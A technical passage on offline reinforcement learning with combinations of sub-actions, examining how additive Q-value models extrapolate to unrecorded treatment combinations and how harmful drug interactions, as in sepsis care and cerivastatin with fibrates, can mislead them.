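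With several joints, an action is "between" the recorded actions if it lies in their *convex hull*, the set of all their weighted averages. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found that extrapolation is much harder outside the hull, where no data limit the error. In a collection of standard datasets, the recorded actions had an average size of about 0.6 to 0.8, but the actions with the highest estimated values almost always lay at the edge of the permitted range. If estimated values rise outside the hull along even one dimension, the maximum can lie outside it too. A drug-dosing policy with the same problem would keep choosing the highest dose allowed.

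*Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) also treats value estimates for unseen actions as usually too high, but argues that most remedies restrict the policy too much. It tries to improve the estimates inside the convex hull of the data and just beyond it. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise works with a neighbourhood around the recorded actions. Landers and colleagues, who study discrete combinations, are stricter and argue that reliable offline learning has to keep the policy within the support of the data. Part of this disagreement probably arises because they consider different kinds of action.

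Value estimates can also be wrong when the true values vary smoothly and the unobserved combination is close to recorded ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted polynomials to exact, noise-free values for ten actions, leaving out two neighbouring states for each action. They always kept both ends of the range, so every gap lay between recorded points. The maximum of the ten curves was still above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched the recorded points exactly but was less accurate in the gaps.

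### Why "nearby" is hard to define for combinations

If we write 1 for giving a drug and 0 for withholding it, the three recorded combinations of A and B are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In any weighted average of these, the two numbers add up to at most 1. The numbers in the missing combination, (1, 1), add up to 2, so it lies outside the convex hull of the recorded combinations.

The same is true of any number of treatments that doctors either give or withhold. The combinations are the corners of a cube, or of its equivalent in higher dimensions, and no corner is a weighted average of other corners. Every unobserved combination is therefore outside the convex hull of the observed ones, even if it is the only one missing, so the encouraging results for actions inside the hull never apply to it.

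Dose levels are a little better. In the 5 × 5 sepsis grid, level 2 of both treatments is halfway between (1, 3) and (3, 1), so it may lie inside the hull, but the highest level of both can never lie inside the hull of the other combinations. Because the levels are quartiles, one step up can also be a small or very large change in dose.

Another way to measure distance is to count the sub-actions that differ. "Both drugs" is then one step from "A alone". But adding a vitamin to a patient's treatment is also one step, and so is adding a drug that reacts dangerously with one the patient already takes. A useful measure would have to separate these two cases, which requires knowledge of drug effects that the missing records would have supplied.

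A flat representation encodes no distance between combinations, so shuffling its outputs before training would not change what the network can learn. A network that receives the sub-actions as inputs treats some combinations as similar, but that similarity comes from how the designer coded the sub-actions.

### Why more sub-actions make it worse

In the toy model, going from 8 combinations to 1,024 multiplies the inflation by only about 2.3, but the loss of coverage is far more severe. The ten-drug hospital described earlier had about 27 recorded decisions for each patient state. That is enough to include all 8 combinations of three treatments, but at most 27 of the 1,024 combinations of ten, so at least 97% of those have no record in that state.

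The clearest analysis of this growth comes from work on teams of cooperating programs, where each member chooses one sub-action. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Believe What You See*, divided all pairs of a state and a joint action into those in the data and those not in the data, and asked how far errors on the unrecorded pairs can distort the values of the recorded ones. For an environment without randomness, they proved that

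largest error on recorded pairs ≤ γ · p / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ · q)] × largest extrapolation error on unrecorded pairs

Here p is the highest probability, over all the recorded pairs, that the new policy's next decision is an unrecorded pair, and q is the highest probability that it is a recorded one. If these probabilities are the same everywhere, then q = 1 − p, and with γ = 0.9 the bound works out as follows:

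| Chance that the next decision is unrecorded | Largest possible error on recorded pairs, as a multiple of the extrapolation error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 4.7 |
| 50% | 8.2 |

A policy that chooses unrecorded combinations in one decision out of ten can therefore have errors on well-recorded treatments that are several times larger than the original extrapolation error. As the number of combinations grows, keeping that fraction low takes more data, but an offline dataset is fixed. Patients' responses also vary, which adds errors that this bound does not include.

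Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on a small task with two states, in which each team member has two choices and the team earns a reward only if all of them choose correctly. The dataset had 32 recorded runs, with the same number of successful runs for each team size. They trained batch-constrained Q-learning, a method designed to limit the policy to actions like those in the data. Its value estimates diverged with four members, although the true values were similar for all team sizes. A four-member team has only 16 joint actions, fewer than the sepsis grid has. Estimates stayed accurate under a second method that calculated its targets only from recorded actions, so the unrecorded actions were very probably the cause of the divergence.

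They also ran larger tests in the strategy game StarCraft II, with 3,000 recorded runs for each scenario. Three methods that rely on estimated values did poorly, while simple imitation of the recorded play, which needs no value estimates, did reasonably well. This fits the same explanation, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of team size, so the small task is better evidence of how the problem grows as teams get larger.

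Clinical systems have comparable numbers of combinations. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), on choosing ventilator settings, still had 1,870 combinations to evaluate after limiting the choice to those in its dataset. It attributes poor value estimates partly to thin coverage of these combinations. As the number of unfamiliar actions grows, it also becomes harder to lower their estimated values by the right amount. *B3C* (2025), on offline learning for teams of agents, warns that a simple penalty on joint actions can become excessive and badly damage performance as the team gets larger.

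Beeson and colleagues expect an additive model to reduce overestimation, because the sub-actions in an unobserved combination often appear in the data in other combinations. An additive model may not be enough when there is very little data. In a small task used by Yang and colleagues, one method's estimates diverged even though it calculated the team's value as a weighted sum of its members' values.

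## What is gained and assumed when sub-actions are treated as independent

In the two-drug example, an additive model values the missing pair by adding its outputs for "A given" and "B given". The same value can be calculated from the three recorded combinations:

Q(both) = Q(A alone) + Q(B alone) − Q(neither)

The decomposition implies that Q(A and B) = Q(A alone) + Q(B alone) − Q(neither). Q(A alone) is the output for "A given" plus the output for "B withheld", and Q(B alone) is the output for "A withheld" plus the output for "B given". Subtracting Q(neither) removes the two "withheld" outputs and leaves "A given" plus "B given", which is Q(A and B).

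In the state s′ used earlier, the true values were 55 for neither drug, 70 for A alone and 65 for B alone. Drug A adds 15 points and drug B adds 10, so under the additive model the two together add 25, and the estimate for the pair is 80. The true value of the pair was 60, so the interaction is −20, and the policy would wrongly prescribe both drugs. More records of the other three combinations would only bring the estimate closer to 80.

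The same calculation works for any number of drugs. The model starts from the value of giving no drugs and adds the separate effect of each drug in the combination. In the ten-drug hospital, it would give a value to every five-drug combination that had no records.

The program can also find the best combination easily because, as Tang and colleagues point out, it can pick the best option for each sub-action separately and combine the choices. For twenty binary treatments, it compares 40 outputs instead of more than a million totals. This shortcut makes the strong assumption that the best vasopressor dose for a patient in a given state is the same whatever the fluid dose.

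### Less variance in exchange for some bias

The *variance* of an estimate measures how much it would change if the hospital had happened to treat different patients. Its *bias* is the error that would remain no matter how many patients the hospital treated. An additive model reduces variance because it has fewer numbers to estimate, but it is biased if the sub-actions interact.

In each state, the flat model has one value for every combination of sub-actions, so its size is the product of the numbers of choices for each sub-action. The additive model's size grows only with the sum of those numbers. With the AI Clinician's 750 states and 25 sepsis treatment combinations, the flat model has 18,750 independent values to estimate and the additive model has 6,750. With the same 750 states and ten drugs that are each either given or not, the flat model has 768,000 and the additive model has 8,250.

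The two-drug case shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose that n patients received each of the four combinations, and that outcomes within each group have a standard deviation of σ. The flat model uses each group's average, which has a variance of σ²/n and no bias. The additive model fits three numbers to the four averages, which lowers the variance to ¾ · σ²/n. But Tang and colleagues show that an interaction of size I then shifts each of the four estimates by I/4. Adding the squared bias to the variance, the additive model is more accurate on average if

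|I| < 2σ/√n

The right-hand side is the standard error of the interaction as estimated from these records. The additive model is therefore more accurate when the interaction is smaller than this error. If survival earns 100 points and 64% of patients survive, σ is 48. The flat model then becomes more accurate above about 23 patients per combination if the interaction is 20 points, and above about 370 if it is 5 points.

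The reduction in variance grows with the number of combinations. If every combination has the same number of patients, the additive model's average variance is 75% of the flat model's for two binary drugs, 36% for the sepsis grid and about 1% for ten binary drugs.

If nobody received both drugs, the additive model fits three averages with three parameters, so it matches them exactly. The whole interaction then becomes bias in the estimated value of the missing pair. A perfect fit to the records is therefore no evidence that this estimate is right.

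The usual error bars don't show how far off the estimate is either. With 300 patients in each of the three observed groups, the estimate for the pair has a standard error of 48 × √(3/300), or 4.8 points, the same as if 100 patients had taken both drugs. In the example, no patient took both, and the estimate is off by 20 points.

Tang and colleagues also make a general argument about variance using *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a family of models can fit random noise. They prove that a lower bound on this measure is smaller for the additive model. A smaller lower bound alone does not show that the complexity is smaller, but their conclusion is sound because the flat model can represent every additive function and many others.

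### Conditions that make the sum exact

The main theorem of Tang and colleagues gives conditions under which the additive model has no bias at all. It uses *state abstractions*, which keep only part of the information in a state. For example, one abstraction might keep only the patient's oxygen level, and another only the blood pressure. Each sub-action d has its own abstraction, φ_d, and z_d = φ_d(s) is the part of the state that it keeps. The theorem has three conditions:

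- **Transitions.** Each part of the state responds only to its own sub-action, independently of the other parts. The probability of reaching any state with the parts z′₁, …, z′_D is p₁(z′₁ | z₁, a₁) × … × p_D(z′_D | z_D, a_D).
- **Rewards.** The reward is a sum with one term for each sub-action: r(s, a) = r₁(z₁, a₁) + … + r_D(z_D, a_D).
- **Policy.** The policy chooses each sub-action by looking only at its own part of the state: π(a | s) = π₁(a₁ | z₁) × … × π_D(a_D | z_D).

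If all three hold, the Q-function of that policy is exactly q₁(s, a₁) + … + q_D(s, a_D). It is as if each treatment were given to a separate patient and the total reward were the sum of the patients' rewards. The designer does not need to know the abstractions, as long as they exist.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps that the value looks ahead. With two sub-actions, it goes as follows.

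1. Looking one step ahead, the value is just the reward, which is a sum by the second condition.
2. Suppose the value for h steps is a sum, q₁(z₁, a₁) + q₂(z₂, a₂). To get the value of a state, average this over the policy's actions. The policy chooses a₁ from z₁ alone, so the average of the first term depends only on z₁. The same holds for the second term and z₂, so the value of the state is v₁(z₁) + v₂(z₂).
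3. Now average over the possible next states. Since z₁ responds only to a₁, the expected value of v₁(z′₁) depends only on z₁ and a₁. Adding the reward gives the value for h + 1 steps:

[ r₁(z₁, a₁) + γ · E v₁(z′₁) ] + [ r₂(z₂, a₂) + γ · E v₂(z′₂) ]

Each bracket contains only one sub-action, so the value is still a sum. Repeating the argument for ever longer horizons gives the full Q-function.

Real clinical tasks seldom meet these conditions. A reward for survival can't be written as a sum over organs, because the failure of one can be fatal however well the others are working. Even the sepsis simulator violates the condition on rewards. A simulated patient dies when three or more vital signs are abnormal, so the harm from low oxygen depends on the other signs.

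### Why nobody can check the exact condition

The sum can also be exact when the conditions fail. If the discount factor is zero, the value is the immediate reward, so the conditions on transitions and policy no longer matter. Tang and colleagues also construct a small problem that violates all three conditions and still has an exactly additive Q-function. To meet the conditions, one action would have to earn a reward of 1 and lead to a state with no further rewards. Instead it earns 1 − γ and returns to the same state, where the policy repeats it forever. The discounted total is still 1, so the violations cancel out.

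To find out whether the sum is exact, one has to compute the Q-function itself. In matrix form it is

Q = (I − γP)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix, R lists the expected reward for every state and combination, and P holds the probabilities of moving from each state and combination to the next under the policy. With two drugs, the additive model is exact if, in every state,

Q(both) − Q(A alone) − Q(B alone) + Q(neither) = 0

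This calculation requires the true rewards and transitions for every combination. If a combination has no records, the data cannot provide these values, so the case for additivity has to come from outside the data.

One might hope that a small violation does only a little damage. Tang and colleagues derive a bound for a learner that plans with an approximate model meeting the conditions on transitions and rewards. If the model's rewards are off by at most ε_r and its transition probabilities by at most ε_p in total, the error in the optimal values is at most

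ε_r / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_p · R_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

where R_max is the largest reward. Suppose the rewards are exactly right, ε_p is only 0.01, γ is 0.99 and R_max is 100. The bound is then 4,950 points, for a quantity that cannot exceed 100 if survival is the only reward. Tang and colleagues call the bound loose, and with a discount factor this close to 1 it offers no practical reassurance.

Training raises another difficulty because Q-learning reaches the final values through a series of intermediate estimates, and the guarantees that it will reach them require the model to represent the intermediate targets as well. Tang and colleagues did not study how the additive form affects this process.

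Lee, Gao and colleagues (2025) relax the conditions somewhat in *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces*. They require each sub-action to directly affect only its own variables, but allow those variables to interact in the reward and in the rest of the system. For example, pushing an object to the right on a flat surface changes only its sideways motion, and pushing it forward changes only its forward motion, but the reward can depend on both. They learn a value for each sub-action and combine the values with another network, which need not add them.

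Their theoretical version finds the best policy if every change that improves one sub-action's own value also improves the whole. Otherwise, it may stop at a policy that no change to a single sub-action can improve. Fluids and vasopressors do not meet even this weaker requirement if blood pressure is one of the variables, because both affect it.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless tested the method on sepsis records from MIMIC-III, with grids from 5 × 5 to 14 × 14. Its estimated results were better than those of the flat model and of Tang and colleagues' additive model. Lee and colleagues caution that these estimates from records do not guarantee better outcomes for patients.

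### What happened in the sepsis simulator

The simulator experiment by Tang and colleagues shows most clearly how treating sub-actions as independent reduces variance but adds bias. Its actions were the eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. Each simulated patient had a heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose level, and some had diabetes. Survival earned a reward of +1 and death −1, and the best possible policy had a value of 0.736. Only ventilation affected oxygen and only antibiotics affected heart rate, as the theorem requires, but antibiotics and vasopressors both affected blood pressure.

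The researchers trained flat and additive networks on datasets of different sizes, ten times for each setting. When the simulated doctors chose among the eight combinations at random, the additive model did better with fewer than about 5,000 patient stays. With more data its lead shrank, and the flat model eventually overtook it, because more stays reduce the flat model's variance but not the additive model's bias.

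The additive model's advantage on small datasets was larger when the doctors chose the best combination less often than chance, including the case described earlier in which they never chose it.

That last case is evidence that an additive model can find a good treatment that nobody tried, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated doctors chose at random among the other seven combinations, so the data held many examples of each treatment being given and withheld for similar patients. Real doctors mostly use a few combinations, so their records contain less information about each treatment's separate effect. The researchers also used the simulator to choose when to stop training each network, which nobody can do with hospital records.

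### What happened with hospital records

Tang and colleagues then compared the two models on the 25 sepsis combinations, using 19,287 patients from MIMIC-III. They set aside 15% of the patients for the final test. They could not try the policies on patients, so they estimated each policy's value with weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. Survival to 48 hours was worth 100 points, so a policy's value can be read as a survival percentage.

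| | Additive policy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value ± standard error | 91.62 ± 2.12 | 90.29 ± 0.51 |
| Effective number of test patients | 178 | 2,894 |

The additive policy also scored higher than the flat one. But its lead over the doctors, 1.33 points, is smaller than its standard error, and the estimate rests on the equivalent of only 178 patients. These figures do not establish that the additive policy would save more lives than the doctors did.

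The recommendations are more informative. Both policies most often recommended less than 500 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, and both agreed with the doctors about 62% of the time. The flat policy almost never recommended more than 500 ml, with or without a vasopressor, while the additive policy and the doctors chose these larger volumes more often. Doctors typically give them to critically ill patients, and the treatment guidelines that Tang and colleagues cite allow more than two litres.

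They suspect that the flat model struggled because the high-dose combinations appeared in few records, and the patients in those records varied widely. The additive model can learn about a high fluid dose from every patient who received one, whatever the vasopressor dose. That explanation is plausible, but the additive model agreeing with the doctors more often does not prove that its policy is better.

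This experiment tested how well an additive model shares information among fairly common treatments, but it hardly tested extrapolation to unobserved combinations. Both policies used a batch-constrained filter, which allowed a combination only if its estimated probability was at least half that of the doctors' most common choice in the same state. A combination with no records for similar patients would almost never pass.

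*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* takes a similarly cautious approach, applying the additive formula only to combinations of ventilator settings in its dataset.

### Unobserved combinations made of observed parts

Beeson and colleagues expect an additive model to overestimate less because the records can contain all the parts of a new combination. Suppose that, of two similar patients on record, one received antibiotics alone and the other received a vasopressor with ventilation. Six of the eight combinations are missing, but the records show each of the three treatments both given and withheld. A flat model takes the maximum over combinations, most of which are missing from the data, whereas an additive model takes it over sub-actions, which the data mostly cover.

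In the example with two patients, suppose all eight combinations are equally good, and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1 for recorded options and between −2 and 2 for unrecorded ones. The flat model's maximum is then too high by 1.45 on average. Beeson and colleagues average the sub-action values instead of adding them, and their version's maximum is too high by only 0.33. In their own simulations, the additive model overestimated less on average at every level of coverage, although its errors sometimes varied more.

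Part of this advantage comes from assuming that each sub-action's value has the same size of error as a whole combination's, and then averaging three of these values. If the model adds them instead, as in the formula of Tang and colleagues, the overestimation is 1.0, still below 1.45.

A more serious limitation is that the argument also assumes the true values are additive. In the two-drug example, the records contain every sub-action, so by this argument the error for the pair should be small. The actual error was 20 points because the drugs interact, and the noise model does not include that interaction.

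Beeson and colleagues compared flat and additive versions of conservative Q-learning, an algorithm that lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and a score of 100 matches an expert one.

| Task | Combinations | Recorded steps | Flat | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, 3 levels per joint | 729 | 100,000 | 79.7 | 92.7 |
| Running robot, 4 levels per joint | 4,096 | 100,000 | 30.2 | 85.4 |
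| Running robot, 6 levels per joint | 46,656 | 100,000 | 32.3 | 84.3 |
| Maze, 15 on-off actuators | 32,768 | 100 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Maze, 15 on-off actuators | 32,768 | 500 | 68.5 | 84.9 |
| Maze, 15 on-off actuators | 32,768 | 5,000 | 96.0 | 99.7 |

In the maze, unlike in the sepsis simulator, the flat model never overtook the additive one. This is unsurprising, since even the largest dataset had fewer steps than there were action combinations. The additive model also trained much faster, taking 20 minutes with six levels per joint, compared with 227 for the flat model.

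These tasks probably suit an additive model better than medicine does. In the maze, each actuator pushes in a fixed direction and the movements add up. The recorded behaviour also came from programs that had learned with additive values, so an additive model can represent the policies that produced the data.

However, an additive model alone was not enough. Beeson and colleagues also trained one on six simulated robots without any correction for offline learning. With expert data, its scores ranged from −1.8 to 3.3, about the same as acting at random. Adding conservative Q-learning raised the scores on the same data to between 99.5 and 120.8. An expert leaves many individual sub-actions untried in a given state, and an additive model can overestimate their values just as a flat model overestimates the values of untried combinations.

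Training details also affected performance. Beeson and colleagues found that averaging the sub-action values scored higher than summing them in all eight comparisons they ran, even though both methods can represent exactly the same functions.

In medicine, an additive model should work well when drugs interact little, but it will probably miss important effects when they interact strongly. The resulting errors could outweigh the benefit of less overestimation.

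### Whether fluids and vasopressors act independently

Because the data cannot show whether effects are additive, Tang and colleagues rely on medical knowledge. They argue that doctors often combine drugs because the drugs work in different ways, as in chronic heart failure, where several classes of medication each bring a separate benefit. They make a similar argument for sepsis. Fluid increases the amount of blood returning to the heart, while common vasopressors such as norepinephrine stimulate the heart muscle and narrow the blood vessels. Both raise blood pressure, but Tang and colleagues do not expect them to interfere with each other.

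The two mechanisms overlap, because norepinephrine also narrows the veins, which pushes pooled blood back toward the heart much as extra fluid would. According to the 2025 review *Right ventricle and venous system*, this can have the same effect as up to a litre of fluid. High doses also increase the resistance the heart pumps against.

In *Norepinephrine potentiates the efficacy of volume expansion on mean systemic pressure*, Adda, Lai and colleagues (2021) tested whether the effects of norepinephrine and fluid are additive in 30 patients with septic shock. They measured mean systemic pressure, which drives blood back to the heart, at two doses of norepinephrine. At each dose they also raised the patient's legs, which moves blood toward the heart and so imitates a reversible dose of fluid. If the effects had been additive, the pressure with the higher dose and raised legs would have averaged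 33.6 mmHg. It averaged 35.6 mmHg, so the two treatments reinforced each other.

Blood flow from the heart showed the opposite pattern. Raising the legs increased it by at least 10% in 15 patients at the lower dose but in only 8 at the higher dose. By this measure, norepinephrine had already produced some of the effect that fluid would have. The same two treatments can therefore interact positively for one outcome and negatively for another.

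The study was small and changed the norepinephrine dose only slightly, in stable patients who had been ill for about six days. It also measured effects over minutes, whereas the sepsis models use four-hour windows. *Venous return and mean systemic filling pressure* describes a study in which the rise in pressure from norepinephrine had begun to fade after 40 minutes. An interaction that matters at the bedside might hardly show up in four-hour totals, which do not record the order of treatments.

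Even if two treatments have additive effects on blood pressure, their effects on survival may not be additive. Suppose a patient's pressure is 50 mmHg, the doctors want at least 65, and either treatment would raise it by 15. Together they would raise it to 80. But either treatment alone reaches the target, so the second probably improves the patient's chances much less than the first. For a policy that aims at survival, the value of the pair would then be lower than the additive model predicts.

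*How I personalize fluid therapy in septic shock?* calls the effects of the two treatments on the veins synergistic, but it reports conflicting observational studies on whether starting norepinephrine early helps patients survive. *Effective hemodynamic monitoring* describes two of these studies. In one analysis of matched patients, those who received vasopressors early needed less fluid and survived more often, while in another they received similar amounts of fluid and died more often. The review notes that the patients treated early in the second study may have been sicker, which is the same confounding by indication that affects the records used for reinforcement learning.

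A trial would need to vary the two treatments separately to measure their interaction properly, for example by comparing four groups, one for each combination of higher and lower doses. CLOVERS, a randomised trial, instead compared overall treatment strategies, one of which prioritised using less fluid. This comparison can show which strategy works better, but it cannot separate the effect of the combination from the effects of its parts.

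## How interactions between sub-actions lead to harmful recommendations

An additive model gives biased values whenever two treatments interact, but the bias does not always change which treatment the policy chooses. Suppose that giving neither of two drugs is worth 0, either drug alone is worth 1, and both together are worth 2 + β, where β is the interaction. If β is 0, the effects add up. If β is −7, the pair is worth −5, much worse than no treatment. Tang and colleagues analyse this kind of example as a single decision, so each value is the immediate reward.

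Suppose first that the records contain all four options equally often. A least-squares fit, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, then shifts each of the additive model's four estimates by a quarter of β, as the previous section noted:

| Treatment | True value | Additive estimate | True value, β = −7 | Estimate, β = −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 0 | −β/4 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Either drug alone | 1 | 1 + β/4 | 1 | −0.75 |
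| Both drugs | 2 + β | 2 + 3β/4 | −5 | −3.25 |

With β = −7, giving neither drug has the highest estimate. The patient misses the benefit of one drug, worth 1, but avoids the harmful pair.

The loss stays this small for every value of β. Both drugs have the same estimated effect, so the policy gives either both or neither. When β is above −2, it gives both, which is the best choice if β is at least −1. Between −2 and −1, a single drug would be better by up to 1 point. When β is below −2, the policy gives neither, which is 1 point worse than giving one.

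### When the pair is rare or missing

Suppose a patient's outcome is 0 with neither drug, 1 with either drug alone, and 2 + β with both, where β is the interaction effect. If no patient on record received both drugs, the additive estimate for the pair is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, whatever β is. With β = −7, the policy gives both drugs, and the patient ends up 6 points worse off than with one. With β = −70, the estimate and the recommendation would not change. In a longer course of treatment, Q-learning would also carry the overestimate back to earlier decisions.

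A few records of the pair hardly change this. The fit weights every record equally, so a combination influences the result in proportion to how often it appears. If the pair appears once for every 100 uses of each other option, its estimate is about 2 + 0.03β, or 1.80 for β = −7.

| Uses of the pair per 100 uses of each other option | Estimate for the pair (true value −5) | Policy's choice | Largest possible loss for any harmful β |
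|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3.25 | Neither | 1 |
| 10 | 0.38 | Neither | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1.80 | Both | 50.5 |
| 0 | 2.00 | Both | No limit |

More data in the same proportions would not correct the additive model's estimate for the pair. With 10,000 patients for each of the other options and 100 for the pair, the estimate is still 1.80 because the other 30,000 records outweigh the pair's 100. A flat model would average those 100 outcomes and estimate about −5. With the additive model, the policy recommends the pair even though the database contains clear evidence that it is harmful.

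The model has one number for the effect of drug A in a given state, whether or not the patient also takes drug B. Least squares sets this number to a weighted average of A's effect without B, which is 1, and its effect with B, which is 1 + β, where β is the interaction between the drugs. If the four options (neither drug, A alone, B alone, or both) are equally common, the weights are equal, and with β = −7 the average is −2.5. If the pair appears only once per 100 uses of each other option, A's effect without B gets 98% of the weight and the average is 0.86. The estimate then comes almost entirely from patients who don't take B, but the model also applies it to those who do.

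Large losses therefore require both a harmful interaction and few records of the pair. The policy loses at most 1 point when a harmful pair is well recorded, and the estimate of 2 is correct when the drugs don't interact, even if the pair has no records. In hospital records the two conditions tend to occur together, because doctors avoid pairs they know to be harmful.

Resampling rare combinations, as described earlier, would help in this example, but only because the data include some records of the pair. Drawing each of those records 100 times as often restores the estimate of −3.25, and the policy stops giving both drugs.

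### Why the sign of the interaction matters

An interaction can reinforce the drugs' separate effects or oppose them. The table shows what happens in each case if the data contain no records of the pair and giving neither drug has a value of 0.

| Value of each drug alone | Interaction β | True value of the pair | Additive estimate | Policy's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | Both | 0 |
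| 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Both | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | −5 | 2 | Both | 6 |
| −1 | −4 | −6 | −2 | Neither | 0 |
| −1 | 7 | 5 | −2 | Neither | 5 |

When two helpful drugs reinforce each other, as in the first row, the estimate for the pair is far too low but still the highest, so the policy makes the right choice. This holds no matter how common the pair is in the records, because drug A helps both with and without B, and any weighted average of two positive effects is positive. The same reasoning applies to two harmful drugs that do even more harm together.

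A weak opposing interaction, as in the second row, is also harmless because drug B makes A less useful but not harmful. But when β falls below −1, A helps patients who don't take B and harms those who do, so a single number for A's effect is wrong for one of the two groups. In the last row, the interaction opposes two harmful effects, and the policy misses a useful treatment but doesn't harm the patient.

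If one drug helps and the other harms, any interaction between them opposes the effect of one of them, so the policy can err in either direction. A reinforcing interaction can also lead to poor decisions at earlier steps, because the model undervalues states in which the pair would be useful.

Tang and colleagues conclude that their additive method is unsuitable when sub-actions interact in a way that opposes their separate effects, such as when two drugs each raise blood pressure but lower it when combined. They place the sepsis task roughly in the safer group, where the interaction reinforces the separate effects, citing evidence that fluids and vasopressors correct low blood pressure better together. But, as the previous section showed, the sign of the interaction can differ between blood pressure, blood flow and survival.

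More drugs mean more interactions to get wrong. An additive policy gives every drug with a positive estimated effect. If eight of the drugs in the ten-drug hospital look helpful for a patient, the policy prescribes all eight. Doctors there give one drug at a time on average, and the 20,000 records almost certainly contain no such combination. The model has no interaction term for any of the 28 pairs that the eight drugs form.

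### A maze in which useful movements are fatal together

Landers and colleagues tested additive learning in a simulated maze with harmful interactions. A position in the maze has several coordinates, each with five possible values. Each coordinate has two on-off sub-actions, one for moving forward and one for moving back, so a maze with eight coordinates has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 action combinations. Movements along different coordinates combine into a diagonal step, and opposite movements cancel out.

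The program starts in one corner and must reach the opposite one. At each step it loses as many points as its remaining distance to the goal, and it gains 10 points for reaching the goal. Falling into a pit ends the run and deducts ten times the starting distance, or about 113 points with eight coordinates.

The researchers placed pits in a growing share of the 6,561 interior positions, where no coordinate is at its lowest or highest value. A safe route along the boundary always remained. When every interior position is a pit, the program can safely combine any seven of the eight forward movements in the starting corner, but combining all eight takes it into a pit.

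The experiment compared three learners. The first was an additive version of batch-constrained Q-learning. The second was implicit Q-learning, which does not split actions into parts and avoids estimating the values of actions outside the data. The third was the paper's own method, BraVE, which assigns values to whole combinations and searches among those in the data. The table gives the average score and the spread between runs.

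| Interior positions with pits | Additive | Implicit Q-learning | BraVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −24 ± 10 | −27 ± 12 | −8 ± 2 |
| 5% | −78 ± 100 | −86 ± 45 | −19 ± 2 |
| 10% | −140 ± 177 | −88 ± 50 | −17 ± 3 |
| 25% | −179 ± 213 | −83 ± 52 | −43 ± 43 |
| 50% | −903 ± 274 | −106 ± 43 | −55 ± 48 |
| 75% | −943 ± 278 | −110 ± 34 | −43 ± 34 |
| 100% | −1,131 ± 0 | −112 ± 23 | −42 ± 22 |

The additive learner and implicit Q-learning performed about equally without pits, but only the additive learner's performance collapsed as pits were added. With pits in up to a quarter of the interior, the additive learner's results varied too much between runs to rank the two firmly, but the difference is clear once pits cover half the interior or more. The comparison with BraVE is weaker evidence about additivity, because BraVE differs from the additive learner in several other ways and was already ahead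 without pits.

The additive learner probably stayed in the starting corner for 100 steps, because its score of −1,131 is 100 times the starting distance of 11.314 and didn't vary between runs. A fall into a pit can't explain that score, since it subtracts only about 113 points and ends the run. Implicit Q-learning's score of −112 is close to the penalty for a single fall.

If that reading is right, the additive learner failed much as it did in the two-drug example with equal records, where the policy gave neither drug. Doing nothing does little harm in one decision, but the harm adds up over 100 steps.

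Landers and colleagues attribute the failure to how the additive model combines values. The model estimates the value of moving up and left together by adding a value for "up" and a value for "left". It learned those values from the positions that each movement leads to, but the diagonal step leads to a third position, which may contain a pit. The sum can then be much too high, and repeated Q-learning updates amplify the error.

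In a second test, the maze had only five pits, and the researchers increased its size by adding coordinates:

| Positions | Combinations | Share of positions with pits | Additive | Implicit Q-learning | BraVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | 20% | −532 | −12 | −8 |
| 125 | 64 | 4% | −580 | −14 | −3 |
| 625 | 256 | 0.8% | −480 | −22 | −6 |
| 3,125 | 1,024 | 0.16% | −147 | −28 | −6 |
| 15,625 | 4,096 | 0.03% | −19 | −38 | −12 |

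The additive learner did worst in the small mazes, so its failure does not require a huge number of combinations. In a maze with 625 positions, pits in fewer than 1% of them ruined its performance. In the largest maze, the pits were so rare that they hardly mattered, and the additive learner did better than implicit Q-learning.

These experiments show that wrongly assuming independence can be enough to make a learner fail, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when a harmful combination is missing from the data. The program that generated the records took the best action 10% of the time and otherwise chose a valid action at random, so it had no tendency to avoid the pits. In the smallest maze, with only 16 combinations, the records probably included many falls. Doctors are more careful, so hospital records would contain far fewer examples of harmful combinations.

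A synthetic maze also can't show how often real treatments interact this strongly, because its designers chose where to put the pits and how large the penalty for falling would be. In the maze that Beeson and colleagues used, movements added up and the additive model did well. Which of the two mazes a medical treatment more closely resembles depends on the drugs involved.

### Drugs that are acceptable alone and dangerous together

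In many dangerous drug pairs, each drug strengthens the other's effect on the body, which pharmacologists call synergy. If a moderate effect helps the patient and an extreme one harms them, the two drugs have an opposing interaction in value, because value depends on the patient's outcome. Synergistic drugs therefore may not have the reinforcing interaction in value that leaves an additive policy's choice unchanged.

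**Cerivastatin and fibrates.** Both lower the level of fats in the blood, and both can in rare cases cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can damage the kidneys. *Incidence of hospitalized rhabdomyolysis in patients treated with lipid-lowering drugs* (2004) used insurance claims for 252,460 patients to estimate how often it put them in hospital. The rates are per 10,000 patient-years:

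| | No fibrate | Fibrate |
|---|---|---|
| **No cerivastatin** | 0 | 2.82 |
| **Cerivastatin** | 5.34 | 1,035 |

An additive model trained without the bottom-right cell would predict a rate of 5.34 + 2.82 − 0 = 8.16 for the pair. The observed rate was 127 times as high. Although the observed rate is based on few cases, the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, 389, is still 48 times the prediction. If the training records included one patient-year on the pair for every 100 on each other option, the model's estimate would rise only to about 38.

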